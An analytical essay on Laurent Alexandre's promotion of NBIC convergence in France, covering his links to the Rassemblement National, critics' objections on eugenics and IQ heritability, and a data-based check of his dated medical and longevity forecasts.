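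Alexandre gave the first talk, on ChatGPT, at a conference in Paris on 19 June 2023. The Fondation Patriots for Europe published the proceedings as *Relever le défi de l'intelligence artificielle en Europe* (2025). He described four possible responses to AI: ban it, accept a "grand remplacement cognitif" by machines, let human and artificial minds live apart, or enhance human brains. The French phrase plays on the "great replacement", the far-right slogan that elites are replacing the native population with immigrants. In the printed text he says that enhancing brains is not a viable solution for humanity's future, which is hard to reconcile with the case he made for it in *Revue Politique* the same year. He also told the Rassemblement National (RN) that it would have to choose a position between transhumanists and bioconservatives. According to the same text, the RN takes a balanced position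 between the two and often leaves such questions to its representatives' consciences.

The party's speakers used him selectively. Aurélien Lopez-Liguori, an RN member of parliament, cited Alexandre to support the view that nations which refuse a technology on ethical grounds disappear. His example was the Chinese empire, which gave up its great fleet in the fifteenth century and later fell under European domination. Jordan Bardella, the party's president, closed the day and cited Alexandre only on research spending, which he put at 2 per cent of national income in France against 4 per cent in Israel and South Korea. The rest of his programme was better-paid teachers, nuclear power, lighter regulation and a preference for national industry. He did not mention NBIC, embryos or brain implants.

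NBIC came up at the conference through another speaker, Laetitia Pouliquen, who ran a think tank called NBIC Ethics. The organisers had to spell out the acronym when they introduced her.

*Le Monde* reported on Bardella's interest in AI on 3 October 2023, in an article that Pièces et main d'œuvre quoted at length nine days later. In the passages the group chose, Bardella is bolder than in his conference speech. He speaks of humans holding "le pouvoir des dieux" (the power of the gods), to colonise space, select embryos and "encadrer" (regulate or manage) genetics. *Le Monde* described a mutual sympathy between him and Alexandre, and noted that both wanted schools to adapt to the new world. It also reported his passion for *Homo Deus*, the bestseller in which the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari imagines humans upgrading themselves into gods. Bardella did take up enhancement here, but his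 words sound at least as much like Harari's as like Alexandre's. Interest in Harari was not limited to Bardella's party, since President Macron had invited him to dinner in September 2017. The Grenoble group calls Alexandre Bardella's "adviser", in quotation marks, but gives no evidence that he held such a post.

Bardella, the RN's president, may have taken a slogan about AI and jobs from Alexandre, if Bernhard Schmid's account is accurate. In *Bardellas Austausch*, an article for the German weekly *Jungle World*, Schmid (2024) reports that Bardella announced at the June 2023 event that "the other great replacement" was coming, meaning that machines would replace human labour. Schmid adds that Bardella saw this replacement as a promise and appealed to Alexandre among others. The printed version of the speech has only a passing reference to dark prophecies about replacement by AI.

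Bardella did not mention NBIC in his speech, but that does not mean he had rejected the idea. Alexandre had moved on to artificial intelligence by the time the party was listening to him.

### How much of the spread is owed to Alexandre

Dupuy had used the acronym in France since 2004, so Alexandre did not introduce it, and Jacq shows that a lecturer in 2016 could still go directly to the American report. Alexandre's influence is easier to see in the images of the tsunami and the high-speed train, and the idea of the thousand-year life, that accompanied the acronym. Ferry and Jutzet explicitly draw on him, and Bernier probably does too. But these few texts are by people who already wrote or lectured, so they are not reliable evidence about the wider public.

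A year-by-year count of "NBIC" in French newspapers would be a better test of Alexandre's influence, especially if it separated articles that name him from the rest, but nobody seems to have published one. Even a steep rise after 2011 might not be due to him. Google hired Kurzweil in 2012 and founded Calico, its company for research on ageing, in 2013, and both events would have given French journalists other reasons to write about defeating death.

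## What critics objected to, and how the dated forecasts turned out

Most of Alexandre's French critics attacked the claims he drew from NBIC convergence, such as those about thousand-year lives and embryo selection, or denied that he could speak for science. They did not dispute that the four fields were converging. Two objections do challenge convergence itself, on the grounds that people know very little about living tissue, especially the brain.

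### Biology sets the pace

*Transhumanisme*, an opinion piece in CNRS Le journal from about 2018, calls Alexandre a "zealous apostle" of transhumanism and the movement an imposture. It argues that research on ageing has made real advances, but none that would let people live for centuries. Fifty years of brain research have taught scientists a great deal but given doctors few treatments. The main obstacle to joining minds to machines is therefore limited knowledge of biology, not the limits of artificial intelligence. To copy a brain, engineers would have to know how it works and how one person's differs from another's, and biologists cannot yet explain how a brain becomes individual.

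If this is right, faster computers and cheaper sequencing don't lengthen lives at the same speed, because the least understood field limits the pace. That is a serious objection to convergence in the strong sense Alexandre needs, but the writer weakens it by overreaching. Nobody could know in 2018 that all transhumanist predictions were false, since the dates for most of them had not arrived. The piece also contains a warning about a humanity divided into immortals and mere mortals, which is hard to reconcile with dismissing the idea as fantasy. The writer's claim that machines could beat people only at certain tasks looks wrong now that general-purpose models write software and solve open problems in mathematics.

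Alexandre does not seem to have answered the piece, but he had already given his view of medical sceptics to Le Quotidien du Médecin. He said that a doctor who struggles to analyse about ten pieces of information cannot compete with machines that process 20,000 billion in a few seconds. He also said that doctors do not understand what is happening because they learn to prevent early deaths rather than to extend life.

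With enough data, the argument goes, computing will get past what biologists fail to understand. This is a serious argument for convergence, and it has at least one great success behind it. In 2020 the AlphaFold program of Google's DeepMind predicted the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequence, a problem biologists had worked on for fifty years. But AlphaFold learned from a huge archive of protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. No such archive exists for treatments that slow human ageing, and building one would take decades because researchers would have to follow people as they age.

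### The computer made of meat

The other objection that bears on convergence concerns a metaphor. In *Le serpenteau transhumaniste* ("The little transhumanist snake", 2020), the mathematician and philosopher Olivier Rey writes that people first called computers electronic brains and then began to call brains computers. He notes Alexandre's fondness for the phrase "un ordinateur fait de viande" (a computer made of meat). Anyone who thinks of the brain this way will find it natural to connect it to a machine and upgrade it.

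The history of a metaphor doesn't show that it is wrong. Cochlear implants exchange signals with nerves and work well enough, whatever the brain turns out to be. Rey's point is stronger against copying a mind or upgrading thought, because engineers would then need to know the brain's code, if it has one. Without a common code, cognitive science and computing have much less to offer each other than the 2002 report assumed. Dupuy had made a similar case in 2006. Alexandre came closest to replying in his 2017 book, where he doubted whether a human being is reducible to a program, but that doubt is hard to reconcile with the phrase about meat.

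Rey also disputes the argument that big companies would not pay for the impossible. He replies that investors make large mistakes, and that a firm can profit from a project that never succeeds if it helps the firm's present business. He thinks the promises keep the public attached to innovation now that people no longer equate it with progress. He expects people to become dependent on the companies. His example is Verily, Google's health company, which announced in 2017 that it would sequence the genomes of 10,000 people and track them for at least four years, partly through a sensor watch. He imagines implants that their makers could switch off remotely. A milder version of this has already happened to some patients. Around 2020, the American company Second Sight stopped supporting the retinal implants it had sold to blind people.

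### Eugenics

Jacques Testart, the biologist behind France's first test-tube baby in 1982, debated Alexandre in the weekly *La Vie* in June 2018. According to Genethique's summary, Testart thought most transhumanist promises were empty but expected them to affect society anyway, and he called eugenics "another word for transhumanism". Alexandre did not deny the connection, but distinguished "negative" eugenics, in which doctors examine an embryo's DNA before deciding whether to implant it, from "positive" eugenics, in which they choose among several embryos or alter one.

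Testart answered that embryo selection does both at once, and he is right about the procedure. A clinic that sequences the genomes of eight embryos and implants one does not implant the other seven. Whether the parents are avoiding a disease or seeking an advantage depends on which results they consider. Testart added that having many embryos outside the body makes selection far more eugenic than abortion. Two years earlier, in his dialogue with Besnier, Alexandre had written that discarding embryos in a test tube would trouble people less than ending a pregnancy. The two men agree on the mechanism, but Testart sees it as a reason to stop selecting embryos, while Alexandre takes it as a reason to expect that parents will accept the practice.

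They also disagreed about whether anyone could stop it. Testart wanted the United Nations to organise citizens' conventions that would set legally binding limits. Alexandre replied that Western governments think fifteen days ahead, the Chinese government fifty years and the technology giants a thousand. He conceded that science creates as many problems as it solves, but did not think it could be stopped.

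The Chinese scientist He Jiankui's announcement of gene-edited babies in November 2018 gave each side an argument. He Jiankui had ignored a worldwide consensus, and a Chinese court then sent him to prison. In Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Pr Axel Kahn : « Améliorer génétiquement des bébés est insensé »*, the geneticist Axel Kahn, who was no ally of Alexandre, said that whoever did it first might go to jail but would leave a name in history, which he thought could be an incredibly strong motive.

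Pièces et main d'œuvre, the Grenoble group, published a longer genealogy, from Condorcet, whose essay on human progress the revolutionary Convention bought for schools in 1795, through the word "eugenics" in 1883 to "transhumanism" in 1957, supposedly a more acceptable name for the same idea. In the same text, the group counts one French child in 27 as "produced in a laboratory" in 2020. But in vitro fertilisation is not selection, and whatever the history of these words, French law now allows genetic tests on embryos only in narrow medical cases.

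One of Alexandre's own columns in *L'Express* is better evidence. A bibliography from the engineering school Mines Paris lists its title as "Encourageons les femmes douées à avoir plus d'enfants" (let us encourage gifted women to have more children). The title is a recommendation rather than a forecast, and following it would require no technology. None of this criticism depends on convergence either. Testart's objection would still apply if embryo selection were the only NBIC promise that came true.

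### Genes, IQ and the right to speak for science

In April 2018 Kahn and twenty other researchers published an article in *Le Monde* against Alexandre's remarks on the heritability of intelligence. Le Quotidien du médecin reported that Kahn called him a "propagandist". A passage translated in Biopolitical Times' *French scientists call for stop to "fake news" about genetics and intelligence* probably comes from the article, though the passage names nobody. The signatories accept that some genetic anomalies do harm, but write that research has found no other gene variants that undoubtedly cause, by biology alone, brain differences that lead to differences in thought or behaviour. They consider it a breach of scientific ethics for scientists to present claims to the contrary as the current state of knowledge.

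A column from that spring, apparently Alexandre's, gives an idea of what had annoyed his critics. It survives on a CIFPR web page of reprinted press articles, *ARMÉNIE 24 AVRIL, anniversaire de la mise à feu et à sang*. He cites the British psychologist Robert Plomin's estimate that genetics accounts for nearly two thirds of intellectual differences, and infers that school and family culture have little influence. He also firmly opposes a debate on genetic differences between races, writing that scholars should make an exception here and put the equality of all human groups before scientific truth.

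The inference about schools is the weak point. Heritability is a ratio: the variation in a trait that goes with genetic differences, divided by all the variation in that trait within a given population. In its simplest form,

h² = V_G / (V_G + V_E)

where V_G is the genetic variation and V_E the variation from everything else. Suppose each is 50, so that heritability is 50 per cent. Now let the country make its schools and homes more alike, until V_E falls to 25. Heritability rises to 50/75, or 67 per cent, although nobody's genes have changed. A figure of two thirds could thus be a sign that schools are doing their work evenly. It does not show that a better school would achieve nothing.

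In *L'héritabilité, un concept utile souvent dévoyé* ("Heritability, a useful concept often misused"), the geneticist de Vienne argues that "50 per cent heritable" does not mean "half of our intelligence comes from our genes". He adds that heritability estimates for humans are too high by an unknown amount, because parents who pass on genes also provide the home. Breeders avoid this problem by assigning plants or animals to conditions at random, which researchers cannot do with babies.

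The signatories' demand for a complete causal chain is stricter than embryo selection requires. A clinic could choose embryos by a statistical score without knowing how any gene acts on the brain, as long as the score predicted differences between siblings. But Alexandre did not make this argument, and a heritability figure alone doesn't show that such a score exists.

Alexandre did not back down, and in *La gestion des inégalités intellectuelles* (2018) he called managing intellectual inequality the main problem of the twenty-first century. The *Progressive Post*, the magazine that printed the article, introduced him as a surgeon and "neurobiologist", though he trained as a urologist. His critics therefore had reason to question his authority, even if some of the fault lay with editors. None of this bears on the NBIC idea itself. A sympathetic reviewer of *La Guerre des Intelligences* had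 already separated the book's solid account of how intelligence develops from its "very personal" ideas about the future.

### The forecasts that have dates

Three of Alexandre's forecasts from the 2016 dialogue were supposed to come true by about 2025, and the 2024 paperback still included all three. His forecasts about machines are for later dates.

| Forecast | Due | State in late 2026 | Score |
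|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal implants with tens of thousands of pixels | before 2025 | An implant with 378 pixels is on sale in Europe | Right kind of device, but late and far coarser |
| Stem-cell treatment of retinal disease | about 2025 | Not an established treatment for macular degeneration | Missed |
| Whole-genome testing of the fetus from the mother's blood, as routine | before 2025 | Routine blood tests look for a few chromosome disorders | Right method, wrong scale |
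| Doctors signing prescriptions that machines write | about 2030 to 2035 | Software can draft them; doctors still decide | Open |
| Artificial intelligence surpassing all humans | 2027 | Ahead of specialists in some fields, not in everything | Open |

Of Alexandre's forecasts in biology, the one about the implant has turned out best. PRIMA is a light-powered chip that surgeons place under the retina, and a pair of glasses projects images onto it in near-infrared light. Holz, Le Mer and colleagues, in *Subretinal Photovoltaic Implant to Restore Vision in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (2025), tested it on 38 people with an advanced form of macular degeneration. Of the 32 they could examine after a year, 26 could read at least two more lines of an eye chart with the glasses than without. Nineteen participants had serious adverse events, most of them soon after surgery and short-lived. The trial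 had no comparison group, and the glasses can also enlarge letters, so the improvement can't be credited to the chip alone.

Ophthalmology Times' *PRIMA, first brain-computer interface, commercially available in Europe* (2026) gives the average gain as 25.5 letters, about five lines. The trial admitted only people who needed letters at least sixteen times as large as a normally sighted person does. Someone who started at that threshold and made the average gain would still need letters five times the normal size. The gain matters a great deal to patients, since it can mean reading again, but it is far short of the better-than-normal artificial eye that Alexandre forecast for 2080.

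According to BCI Intel, a website that tracks brain implants, later versions could have 10,000 pixels, which is still fewer than Alexandre hoped for. PRIMA's history also complicates his complaint that France was absent from these technologies. The Paris company Pixium Vision put the first one in a patient in 2018, and the American firm Science Corporation bought Pixium's assets in 2024.

On stem cells, Holz and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no therapy could yet restore sight in the disease they were treating. American regulators did approve a gene therapy for one form of Leber's congenital amaurosis in 2017, five years after the three-patient experiment that Alexandre cited, but it helps only people with faults in a single gene.

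The prenatal forecast failed. Since 2019, French health insurance has paid for a blood test for Down's syndrome when a first screening shows a raised risk. The test checks for excess material from one chromosome and does not read the child's whole genome. Doctors still confirm a positive result by amniocentesis or a similar procedure. Sequencing became cheap, as Alexandre expected, but screening for "thousands of diseases" also requires doctors who can interpret thousands of results and a public system willing to pay for them.

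With the forecast about prescriptions, too, machines can do more than institutions allow. A language model can already propose a diagnosis and a treatment from a written case, which few doctors would have believed possible when Alexandre gave the interview. There has been much less change in who signs prescriptions and who is responsible for mistakes. Alexandre has been right about the general direction of computing. In 2016 he and Besnier wrote that the areas in which people outdo machines were shrinking, and those areas have since shrunk faster than most specialists expected.

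Progress since then has been uneven across the four fields. Information technology has advanced the most. Biotechnology has produced gene therapies for a few inherited diseases, and nanotechnology mostly supplies components, such as the fat particles that carry the active molecule in some Covid vaccines. Cognitive science still can't explain thought well enough to make brain enhancement possible. AlphaFold and the vaccines are cases of one field helping another, but they don't show that all four are accelerating together.

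### Nine months for every year

Alexandre's rule that a year of ageing brings death only nine months closer assumes that life expectancy rises by three months a year, or about nine years between 2015 and 2050. Readers can check this pace against official French figures for period life expectancy, which is the average length of life if the death rates of one year applied throughout life.

The rule that life expectancy rises by three months a year was once almost exactly correct. In the series that Ined (2026), the French institute for demographic studies, published in March, women's life expectancy rose from 69.2 years in 1950 to 84.7 in 2010, and men's from 63.4 to 78.0. According to *En 2025, le solde naturel en France est négatif* (2026), from the national statistics office Insee, women's life expectancy rose from 85.1 years in 2015 to 85.9 in 2025, and men's from 79.0 to 80.3.

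| Months of life expectancy gained per year | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–2010 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 2005–2015 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 2015–2025 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Needed in 2025–2050 for twenty added years since 2015 | 9.2 | 9.0 |

The last row interprets "a few decades" of added life expectancy as 20 years, the lowest reading. Women gained 0.8 of a year in the first ten years, so for the forecast to hold they must gain another 19.2 in the remaining 25, at more than nine times the recent pace. Men must gain at nearly six times their recent pace. If "a few" means three decades, life expectancy must rise by about fourteen months every year, faster than people age.

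Covid explains only part of the slowdown. Between 2015 and 2019, before the epidemic, women gained 1.5 months of life expectancy a year and men 2.1.

Better treatment of the diseases that kill the young and middle-aged could not close the gap either. Insee puts the remaining life expectancy of a 60-year-old at 27.9 years for women and 23.9 for men. If nobody in France died before 60, life expectancy at birth would therefore be 87.9 years for women and 83.9 for men, a gain of only 2.0 and 3.6 years. If nobody died before 80, it would be 91.5 and 89.6. Twenty extra years would take women to 105. For that to happen, death rates among the very old would have to fall drastically, which means slowing ageing. None of the treatments for ageing in Alexandre's timetable, which ran to 2025, is in use.

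The nine-month phrase can also sound truer than it is. By Insee's 2025 figures, a man of 60 can expect to live another 23.9 years, and a man of 80 another 9.6. Even with no medical progress, those twenty years bring his expected death only 14.3 years closer, or 8.6 months per year, because a man who reaches 80 has survived the risks that killed others earlier.

Period figures leave out all future progress, so they are a slightly unfair test of an optimist's forecast. Insee has also estimated the life expectancy of children born in 2022 if death rates keep falling as they did in the 2010s. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Les enfants nés en 2022 peuvent espérer vivre 93 ans* reported the results as 93 years for girls and 90 for boys. Both are less than half the 200 years that Alexandre thought would soon be ordinary.

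Official expectations have since fallen. Blanpain, Pariset and colleagues (2026), in *Projections de population 2026*, a working paper for the council that advises the French government on pensions, extended past trends to 2070. Depending on the baseline years, life expectancy in 2070 would be 2.7 to 3.6 years higher than in 2025 for women and 4.8 to 6.4 years higher for men. Every baseline gave a lower result than Insee's central projection of 2021. Blanpain and colleagues stress that projections are not predictions. A projection from past death rates cannot account for a drug that nobody has invented, and such a drug could still arrive in the 2030s. But if life expectancy keeps rising at the past decade's pace until 2035, it would then have to rise by more than a year every year to gain even two decades by 2050.
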